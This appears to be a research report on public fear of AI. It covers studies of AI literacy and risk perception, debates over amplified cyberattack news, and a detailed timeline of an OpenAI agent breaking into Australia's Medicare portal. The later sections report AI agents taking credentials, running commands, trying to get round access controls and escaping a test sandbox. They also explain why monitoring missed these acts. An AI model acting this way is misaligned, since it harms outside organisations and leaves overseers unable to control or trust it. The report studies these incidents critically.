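Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to people seeing AI as magical. A person who does not know how a program could judge whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does, and that awe makes the program attractive. Someone who knows about pattern matching finds the same feat less impressive. In Study 4, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Seeing AI as magical accounted for only part of their greater receptivity, roughly 10% to 30% according to the published estimates. The same pattern appeared in Study 5, which added a measure of awe.

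Study 7 offers better support for the explanation because the researchers randomly assigned people to consider different kinds of task. Among people who considered tasks such as writing an opinion piece or counselling dying patients, the less knowledgeable were keener on AI. Among those who considered tasks such as checking facts or analysing medical test results, the more knowledgeable were keener, as the executives would have expected. In an additional experiment, the researchers described AI-written songs to 1,032 people as either magical or efficient. They expected the efficient description to weaken the link between low literacy and receptivity, but the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

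### Whether people who know less are more afraid

People with lower AI literacy feared AI more in the one study where Tully and colleagues measured both literacy and fear. In Study 5, the researchers asked 1,000 participants how much they feared that AI would make people lose their humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, or leave people unable to connect with each other. Each additional correct answer on the AI literacy quiz was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet people with lower literacy were also more willing to use AI.

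This supports the deficit model only slightly. The published statistics imply that quiz scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in fear, so knowing a person's score barely helps predict whether that person is afraid. Two people with the same score could easily differ in fear by several points.

The quiz is also a poor test of technical understanding. Claude and ChatGPT wrote its 17 questions at the researchers' request, and none asks how a chatbot produces text. One asks which of four things is not a likely future use of AI, and the answer is time travel. Another counts "are programmed by computer code" as a correct description of AI systems and "are programmed using data" as a wrong one, so a person who knows that training data shape a language model's behaviour could lose a mark for choosing the second.

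A good score may partly reflect general education. In Study 3, scores on the same quiz correlated at 0.51 with scores on questions about history, biology, geography and literature. AI literacy still predicted AI use in that study after the researchers controlled for general knowledge. They did not measure general knowledge in Study 5, so the link with fear might come from education, or from something that goes with it, such as a secure job.

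Other research links knowledge with more worry. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Someone who knows that a chatbot can invent a legal case has a reason to worry that someone who thinks it looks up answers in a database does not. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites the opposite result from a 2023 study by Said and colleagues, in which people with more AI knowledge tended to underestimate its risks. However, many AI risks have no agreed figure to compare people's estimates with, so a low rating is not necessarily an underestimate.

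Kieslich and colleagues asked 488 Germans whether the benefits of using AI for legal advice or mediation in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord outweighed the risks. How highly people rated their own AI knowledge had no clear effect on their answers. Belief that AI can make fair recommendations mattered far more, but all the factors examined, including age, politics and education, together explained only about 11% of the variation in answers.

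That survey measured self-rated knowledge, which can differ greatly from what a person knows. Somebody who has read many articles about AI may feel well informed and still believe in the database, while an engineer who knows how much remains unexplained may claim only moderate knowledge. If the people who rate their knowledge highest are not the ones who know the most, a study can find no link between self-rated knowledge and fear even when objective knowledge is linked to fear. Self-ratings can even be high where actual knowledge is low, as they were among the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food.

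### Why students worry more about a named risk

Education in computing is another rough measure of knowledge, and the results are more complicated. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students at one private American university, most of them in computer science or data science. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as privacy and misinformation, from 1 to 5. They also rated the risk in ten scenarios that involved many of the same dangers without naming them.

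Named risks scored 3.70 on average, while the scenarios scored 2.98. Privacy, for example, scored 3.98 as a named risk but 3.14 when students read about a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits. The paper also gives the scenario average as 3.10 in one place, but the ten published scores average 2.98.

Yu and colleagues think this shows that students can recognise a risk in the abstract but fail to apply that knowledge. The students' answers may also be sensible responses to different questions. "Privacy" covers everything from a smart speaker to mass surveillance, and a student can worry about the whole range while thinking the speaker is fairly safe. Unlike a bare label, a scenario also describes something useful. Opinion poll questions are mostly about named dangers, so the results may show more concern than people would feel when deciding whether to use a particular product.

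The comparison between fields of study goes against the deficit model. In the published ratings, average concern about named risks was about 4.0 among computer science students, 3.7 among data science students and 3.1 among other students. The groups did not differ clearly on the scenarios, but the computing students were more willing to adopt the systems described. In Tully's Study 5, the least knowledgeable people were also both more worried and more willing. Both results show that fear and receptivity can rise together, though they differ on which people have more of both.

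Only 23 students came from other subjects, and the survey did not test anyone's knowledge. Computing students may also differ from others for reasons unrelated to their courses. People who already find AI interesting choose to study it, and they may have read about its dangers before they arrived.

### When people learn something new

Surveys taken only once cannot show whether learning changes fear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer. It reports a study at Harvard University in March 2026 in which audience members answered the same questions before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

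The audience twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose among seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 40–60% (midpoint 50%) to 60–80% (midpoint 70%). The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% chose the same range, 33% moved up and 7% moved down.

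Newcomers changed most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship with how much risk people saw, which fits poorly with the view that fear of extinction comes from not having heard the arguments properly.

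The study has serious limits. The 89 people were about half of an audience that had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimate was far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. One of the two researchers was the speaker. There was no control group, and nobody asked the participants again a month later. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker, or because they could guess what the organisers hoped to find. The result is reasonable evidence that hearing a case for danger can raise fear for at least an hour in people open to the idea, but it is not evidence about teaching people how AI works, because the audience had not come to learn that.

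A larger experiment did have a control group, but it measured trust instead of fear. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes how researchers randomly assigned 744 Americans to read news excerpts about AI developments in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships, and another 747 to read about developments in the same fields that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI developments less, especially in relationships. How well they understood what they read mattered less than their emotions and how much benefit they saw for society. In medicine, people trusted AI less mainly because they felt less excited about it, not because they feared it.

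The results did not depend on how much people already knew about AI or science. This makes it harder to argue that ignorance causes most of the distrust. But the researchers randomised the subject of the news, not the readers' knowledge, so the experiment cannot show what effect a good lesson on AI would have.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A proper test would randomly assign people to learn how AI works and then measure whether their fear changed. Tully and colleagues did not try this because AI literacy is hard to change in a short time, but they recommend it for future research.

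The participants should come from a random sample of the public, since people who sign up for a course on AI already differ from people who do not. One group would take a few hours of lessons on how developers train a model, how it produces text and what an agent's tools let it do. A second group would spend the same time on arguments about AI's dangers and benefits, with no technical content. A third would learn about something unrelated, such as how vaccines work, to show how much answers change simply because people take lessons and fill in surveys. Researchers who disagree about the danger should approve the technical lessons, because a teacher's choice of examples can make the same facts soothing or frightening.

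Everyone would take a factual test and answer questions about fear before the lessons, just afterwards and several months later. The test should cover how AI systems work, as the Searchlight survey did. People should also rate their own knowledge, so that researchers can see whether confidence or actual knowledge affects fear. Researchers should ask separately about job loss, misuse by people, AI agents overstepping and extinction, because an average across all four could hide a fall in one fear and a rise in another.

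The experiment would have to be large. If the whole link between literacy and fear in Study 5 is causal, and the lessons raise literacy scores by one standard deviation (a measure of how far scores spread around their average), fear would fall by about 0.11 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. With *d* = 0.11, each of the three groups would need about 1,300 people, before allowing for dropouts.

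If the technical lessons raised test scores and reduced fear for months, the deficit model would be right about the fears that fell. If scores rose but fear did not change, ignorance, however common, would not be what sustains the fear. The lessons could also increase fear, most plausibly of agents overstepping, since most people start out picturing AI as something that could hardly do that.

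## How people judge a danger they cannot inspect

People who do not know how an AI agent works still have to decide whether to be afraid of it, just as they do with nuclear reactors and pesticides. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what people rely on instead of technical knowledge. People go by what kind of danger it seems to be, how the danger makes them feel, which examples come to mind and what others tell them.

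### Dread and unknown risk

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues investigated why people accept some risks but object to others that kill fewer people. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants gave the least deadly item a risk score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times the risk of that item. They also said how much safer each item would have to become before they found it acceptable.

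Participants then rated every item on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether they know about it, whether scientists understand it and whether it is new. The other four covered whether death is immediate or delayed, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether an accident would probably be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it.

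Many of these scales overlapped. If people rated an item as new, for example, they usually also rated it as involuntary and poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines scales whose ratings rise and fall together, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the 30 items.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) described a larger study of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, which produced the now-familiar dimensions of dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits. Unknown risk is high when a hazard seems new, unobservable, poorly understood by science, and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles low on both. Dread mattered more for policy because the higher a hazard scored on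 it, the more people wanted strict regulation.

Slovic also compared how different groups ranked the original 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest. The experts were 15 professional risk assessors.

| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
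| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a typical year, while the other groups' ratings followed it only loosely. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) tested whether mistaken beliefs about death tolls explained this difference by asking people to estimate the deaths. The League members and students gave nuclear power the highest risk rating but the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They were worried about a disastrous year, in which many expected more than 10,000 people to die. A lecture on nuclear power's good safety record would therefore have told them little they did not already believe.

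This research explains differences in fear between hazards better than differences in fear between people. The two dimensions come from average ratings, which hide disagreement. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, argued that such ratings account for only around a fifth of the differences between individuals. The group of experts was also small, at fifteen people, and no risk assessor specializes in everything from X-rays to police work.

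### Feeling and memory

People often judge how risky something is by whether they have a good or bad feeling about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. The main evidence is that people tend to see useful technologies as safe and useless ones as dangerous, although a technology can be both useful and dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) found that this tendency became stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also found that telling people about only the benefits or only the risks of nuclear power often changed their views of both. People who read that nuclear power was very beneficial tended to lower their estimate of its risk, though they had learned nothing about that risk.

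Something similar may happen with AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do in future. Perceived risks and benefits together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how positively people rated the 71 prospects on average. Perceived likelihood made no clear difference. This is consistent with people judging by feeling, but also with people calmly weighing risks against benefits. Either way, how bad someone says a use of AI would be may reveal little about how likely they think it is.

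Availability is a different shortcut, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973). In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often Americans died of 41 causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers report murders but not most strokes, so murders are easier to think of.

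The availability of examples can make people fear AI too much or too little. Films supply vivid examples of machines turning on humans, and a poll question about extinction may bring them to mind. But nobody can remember a real catastrophe caused by AI, and people often dismiss a kind of disaster that has never happened. Ordinary failures of AI agents are probably even harder to bring to mind, because they don't make interesting films and most happen out of public view.

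### Accidents as signals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and researchers expected few if any later cancer deaths. Yet Slovic argued that no other accident in American history had cost society so much. The clean-up alone cost about $1 billion. Regulators imposed stricter rules on reactors elsewhere, opposition to nuclear power grew, and utilities turned to more expensive sources of electricity.

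Slovic argued that people can read an accident as a signal of future risk. The public learns almost nothing new about trains from a crash, even one that kills many people. But a small reactor accident can lead people to think that those in charge do not understand the system and that a much larger accident could follow. They then respond to the accident they expect as well as the one that happened. According to Slovic, accidents have the most signal value when the hazard scores high on dread and unknown risk.

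Three Mile Island is a good example of this, but some of the nuclear industry's later losses would have happened without the accident. American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before it, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

Incidents involving AI agents can be signals in this sense. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk in September 2026 in response to incidents that had done little damage. A faulty software update, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, is closer to the train crash, because people already knew that updates sometimes break computers.

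### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

Researchers often assert that AI is high on both dimensions, but direct measurements are harder to find. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but the study did not ask people about either. The claim therefore has to rely mainly on surveys that asked about similar characteristics.

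AI appears to score high on dread, but below nuclear weapons. In a Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but in YouGov's survey of extinction threats, far fewer people named AI than nuclear weapons as a likely cause. Lack of control is another part of dread, and in a 2025 Pew survey more than half of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. People can decide not to use a chatbot, but they cannot easily stop an employer from replacing them with AI or an AI agent from breaking into a database that holds their records.

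AI is harder to place on the dimension of unknown risk. Chatbots are far more familiar than nuclear reactors ever were, but most users do not know how they work, and developers cannot fully explain their behaviour. Laypeople who describe AI as "poorly understood by science" are largely right.

"AI" is also a much broader term than "nuclear power" or "X-rays". A program that corrects spelling might sit near home appliances on Slovic's map, and a system that could escape human control might sit near nuclear weapons. When a pollster asks about AI in general, each person chooses which of these to think about.

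Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups according to their answers to nine Pew questions about the risks and benefits of AI. The largest group was "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), followed by "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%). The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving.

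Knowledge of language models is unlikely to explain why someone worries about drunk drivers, so part of what looks like fear of AI may be a general tendency to see the world as dangerous, or a habit of choosing the stronger answer in surveys. The pattern did not hold when people compared AI drivers with human ones. Their answers then depended on how much they trusted AI, not on how worried they were.

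### How a danger gets larger or smaller as news of it spreads

Few people see an AI incident for themselves, so most rely on someone else's account. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) describe how such accounts can make a hazard's social effects much larger or smaller than its direct harm. After an event or a published warning, scientists, officials, companies, journalists and friends select some of the facts, interpret them and pass them on. People who hear these accounts form a view of the danger and may change what they buy, how they vote or whom they trust. These reactions become news too, and can lead to new laws, lawsuits and lost sales, sometimes for related products not involved in the event.

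A cyberattack on French supermarkets in October 2026 shows most of these steps. The attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to the Associated Press report *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (Charlton and Durbin, 2026). Hackers reportedly forced refrigeration systems into a continuous defrost cycle and set temperatures as high as 50°C. Some shops had to throw food away.

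The danger existed before the attack, but probably few shoppers knew about it. In August the security firm Claroty had published a report on weaknesses in two makes of refrigeration controller, and found that many controllers of one make could be reached directly from the internet. A technical report about fridge controllers is unlikely to frighten anybody, even when the weakness is serious. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation, the opposite of amplification.

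Experts gave journalists different interpretations of the attack. Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, told the Associated Press that such an attack was not very difficult and that the supermarkets had almost certainly left the controls open to a wider network. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said an AI company's experiment might have caused it, as in OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website. Charlton and Durbin wrote that it was unclear whether AI had played any part. They dated the Australian breach, apparently the Medicare incident, to "last month", when the news came out, but OpenAI's agent had acted in June.

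Chandrasekaran's suggestion was reasonable as speculation but now looks very unlikely. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), a security company's analysis from 13 November, describes a second wave of attacks in seven other countries on 1 and 2 November and reports that France had attributed the sabotage to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the hackers had prepared in advance. They may have used AI tools, but the evidence points to deliberate sabotage by people rather than an agent that strayed from its task.

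The word "amplification" can mislead because it suggests that a public reaction has a correct size, determined by the direct harm. A much larger reaction may be justified if an accident is a sign of worse to come. The framework can describe how concern about AI spreads, but it cannot show that the concern is too large.

### Lawson, Marcus and the merging of separate reports

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, soon used the French supermarket attack in an argument about AI. On 22 October, he wrote in *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) that AI agents may have facilitated the attack and that US banks were "taking hits from AI agents". He also listed a wave of cyberattacks in Japan, the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a Latin American hacking group. He concluded that regulators should not concentrate on the most advanced future models, because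 existing ones were already doing serious damage.

Sean Lawson, who has studied alarm about cybersecurity, replied the next day. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accuses Marcus of "conflation", or merging several different threats into one that looks larger. Lawson also objects to "strategic ambiguity", or wording vague enough for readers to supply the alarming conclusion themselves; "appropriation", or using the fear caused by one kind of event to warn about another; and "determinism", or treating future harm as certain.

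Lawson is right about the refrigerators. Lawson says the page Marcus linked to did not mention AI agents, and quotes a Politico report in which experts thought the hackers had probably used traditional methods. "May have been facilitated by agents" was literally true, since nobody could rule it out, but the same could be said of almost any cyberattack in 2026. In a list of AI incidents, readers would naturally take it to mean that agents were involved.

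The bank story also became more alarming as it spread. In *Scoop*, the Axios report that Marcus cites, Mills (2026) says that banks had found "unauthorized" agents in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given an AI assistant their login details and permission to use the account, so "unauthorized" meant that the bank had not approved the access. This is still risky, particularly if the assistant can move money. But Mills reports no losses, whereas "taking hits" suggests attacks on the banks.

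Part of Mills's report is more troubling than Lawson's reply suggests. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to take actions that their users had not asked for. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity, so such cases are hard to count. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, but this is less reassuring because other banks could not tell the difference.

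Lawson's own criticism is careless in places. Lawson says Marcus groups AI's effects on education with the cyber incidents as "news of this sort", but Marcus mentions education later, as an example of the wider problems that existing models cause. Lawson also lists "alarmed" and "racing" among the words that make Marcus's piece frightening, but both come from a passage Marcus quoted about the banks.

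The charge of conflation is fair about remedies, because the problems need different fixes. Supermarkets could have prevented much of the refrigeration damage with firewalls and newer controllers. Banks can limit AI assistants to reading account information, and stopping a developer's own agents from overstepping requires changes at the AI company. A reader who sees these problems as one threat may support a measure that helps with only one of them. But Marcus was arguing that today's models can already cause harm, so it makes sense to collect different examples, provided that AI was involved in each.

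Later reports support Marcus's broader claim: he was broadly right about the rise in AI-assisted attacks, though wrong to use the refrigerators as evidence for it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and that many were thought to involve AI. In late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

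In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a related complaint about AI companies that rehearse for the "day after" a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Lawson argues that news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried enough to plan for it. A rehearsal is indeed poor evidence, since organisations sensibly rehearse for fires they do not expect. A company's forecast that an attack will happen within a year is somewhat better evidence, because its staff may know things outsiders do not. The forecast would be better evidence still if the company published its reasons.

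### What frightening headlines do to readers

Some critics of extinction warnings make the opposite complaint to Lawson's. They worry that talk of AI ending humanity makes people care less about harms already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various dangers.

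The extinction headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. Raising concern about one danger of AI therefore does not seem to lower concern about another, at least over a few minutes.

The experiments are good evidence that headlines can raise a particular fear, because participants did not choose which ones to read. They cannot show how long the effect lasts or what happens after months of coverage. People outside an experiment also see competing headlines and can ignore all of them. Overall concern about AI in Quinnipiac's polls hardly moved after the warnings of September 2026, so an effect found right after reading does not necessarily lead to a lasting change in public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi also measured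 participants' concern, not government attention. Legislators have limited time, so a law about extinction could delay a law about bias even if the public worries about both.

### When dread is a good reason for caution

Judgements based on dread or novelty can be rational. Slovic thought the public's idea of risk was in some ways richer than the experts', because it included considerations that a count of annual deaths leaves out.

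Recorded deaths can understate the danger of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 200,000. The second kills an average of 200 people a year, twice as many as the first, but in most centuries it would kill nobody, and someone comparing recorded deaths would wrongly rank the first as more dangerous. People can usually learn from their mistakes with smaller hazards and correct them, but a disaster that ended humanity would leave nobody to do so.

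Novelty matters because a short safety record is weak evidence that a technology is safe. If a technology has run for *n* years without a disaster, and its yearly risk has stayed constant, the highest yearly risk still reasonably consistent with that record is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), using the usual 95% standard. This is about 3% after 100 years and about 26% after ten. The real risk may be close to zero in both cases, but the newer technology has not run long enough for its record to show this, so a person who is warier of it for that reason is not mistaken.

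Control and fairness are moral considerations as much as facts about danger. A mountaineer accepts a high risk of death in return for something they want. Someone whose medical records an AI agent might expose during an experiment has not agreed to that risk and may not benefit from the experiment. People can consistently demand a higher standard of safety for the experiment than for mountaineering, even if its expected harm is smaller.

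But dread does not indicate how probable a disaster is, and avoiding what people dread can lead to more deaths. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer (2006) estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. People can also dread the wrong cause. Someone who came to fear AI because of the French supermarket attack might call for tighter rules on AI companies. Such rules might have other merits, but they would have left the refrigeration controllers open to the internet.

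## Why the activity of AI agents is discovered late

People who judge AI agents by incidents in the news are often judging what the agents did months earlier. Part of this delay is detection lag, the time it takes the company running an agent to discover what the agent did. Another part is notification lag, the time the company then takes to tell the affected party. An affected organisation may then take more time to tell the public.

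The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. On 23 November, after a senator asked for them, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age used them to work out who knew what and when.

### Ninety-seven days

OpenAI was still training and evaluating the model behind the agent, which was not working for a customer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a small blog's comparison of the published accounts, the task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The portal belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said he assumed the research had a commercial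 purpose. But nobody needs the answer in a training exercise, which probably made it less likely that anyone would ask how the agent had got it.

All dates in this table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal at around 4–5am | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
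| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42am | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email at 2.12pm | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 5 |

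Detection therefore took about 54 days and notification about 29 more, and another 14 days then passed inside the government. Many reports date the breach to 18 June, which is the date in American time. Some count 84 days from breach to notice, but this combines an American date with an Australian one. The gap was 83 days in either time zone.

How those 83 days divide between the two lags is less certain. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, but somebody may have noticed it earlier. If so, the detection lag was shorter and the notification lag longer, which would make OpenAI look better at monitoring and worse at telling people.

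Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that, when the news broke, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not told the government for three months because it did not know about the breach. That explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the next 29.

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security weaknesses. This is a normal way for an independent researcher to report a bug, but OpenAI was reporting what its own system had done to a government. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, but OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government than a public inbox.

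Some of the government's 14 days were also avoidable. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, so the email waited almost 36 hours. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's security team began checking whether the weakness was real. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to the Guardian report. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day.

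The tabled messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. This suggests that staff in Canberra also wanted a complete account before speaking, which was the excuse OpenAI later gave, but it does not prove that they held the news back.

### What the agent reached

Nobody has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, mostly for researchers. Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information the agent accessed "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as "containing private information", which does not match the government's account.

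In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open other systems. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gave a more serious account. In that account, as summarised in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own behind. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggests that this may explain why the government was so alarmed.

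Access to credentials matters because a password stored next to harmless aggregate spending figures might let somebody into a system that holds personal records. There is no sign that the agent used the Medicare credentials in this way.

The accounts also differ on what the agent wrote to the server. Albanese said it wrote data to a government database, while OpenAI said it wrote files. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and suggested that the files may have been chart images, which the portal had long produced automatically when visitors asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was "still unclear" whether the episode would count as a hack. Both opinions came before OpenAI's fuller account, and the commands and credentials described there make an innocent explanation less likely.

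Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity log by early October, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders could not check the claim that the agent saw no personal records. The government's forensic investigation gives that claim some support beyond OpenAI's word, but the government got much of its information from OpenAI.

OpenAI's models accessed systems at three other Australian agencies that June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reports that Marles called these interactions "entirely normal" on 24 September. But OpenAI later reported that a model had retrieved system settings and logs at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents downloaded survey totals and configuration details, and OpenAI was unsure whether these should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute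 of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get round access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI reports no access to individual records at any of the agencies.

### Why nobody noticed at the time

OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. No staff could read that many records. One person reading a record every minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to read one billion.

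Software can do the first reading, but rare events are hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose one run in ten million involves a serious intrusion, or 100 in a billion. Over a billion runs, a detector that catches 99% of the intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 would produce 99 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Staff would have to examine about 1,000 alarms to find each real intrusion. If the company makes the detector less sensitive to save staff time, it will miss more intrusions.

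The number of runs is only part of the explanation. By late September OpenAI said its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and "paged our team for urgent human review", according to Smalley and Greig. If that is true, the company had monitoring that could catch such a case within about three months of the breach. The claim deserves some caution, because a company that knows about an incident can easily make sure its new monitoring would have caught it, and the next incident may look different.

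A more basic cause is that OpenAI was not looking. It began the review because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forlini reports that OpenAI also learned of that breach only afterwards, and that it blamed poor monitoring and alarms in its own report. The Medicare incident had happened a month earlier, and without the more conspicuous break-in, OpenAI might have discovered it much later or not at all.

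The Australian government could also have noticed the agent, since it was using a government server. But the portal is meant to answer requests for statistics from the public, and the agent began with ordinary requests of that kind. Ransomware victims learn of a breach when the attackers demand money, but an agent that only takes a number and leaves gives the victim little reason to look for one. The portal was also an old system, and its data has since moved to a better-protected platform. Albanese said the government's inquiry would examine why Australian security agencies failed to detect the breach before OpenAI reported it.

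Outsiders can sometimes recognise such activity from its traces. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, told The Record that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. It is not clear whether the Medicare incident was connected. The finding shows that agents' traffic can be distinguished from ordinary visits if someone looks for signs of agents.

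Developers can also discover an agent's activity late because they are wrong about what a test system can reach. In its September assessment of four break-ins by its Claude models, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Developers who think a test is sealed off have no reason to check whether it has harmed anyone outside. A command that attacks a pretend company also looks the same in the log as one that attacks a real company, and the log of a cybersecurity test should be full of such commands. OpenAI's research environments, by contrast, had live internet access for their work, and their weak point was the lack of effective limits and alarms.

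Finally, a company that discovers an intrusion by its own agent may not know whom it has to tell, or when. Data breach laws usually place the duty on the organisation that holds the data, and mostly concern personal information. OpenAI was the source of the intrusion and believed that no personal information was involved. It applied its own disclosure thresholds. It decided that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below them because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI's post did not state the thresholds. The institute might reasonably have wanted to know that an agent had tried to bypass its access controls, even though the attempts failed.

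### How the delay compares with other agent incidents

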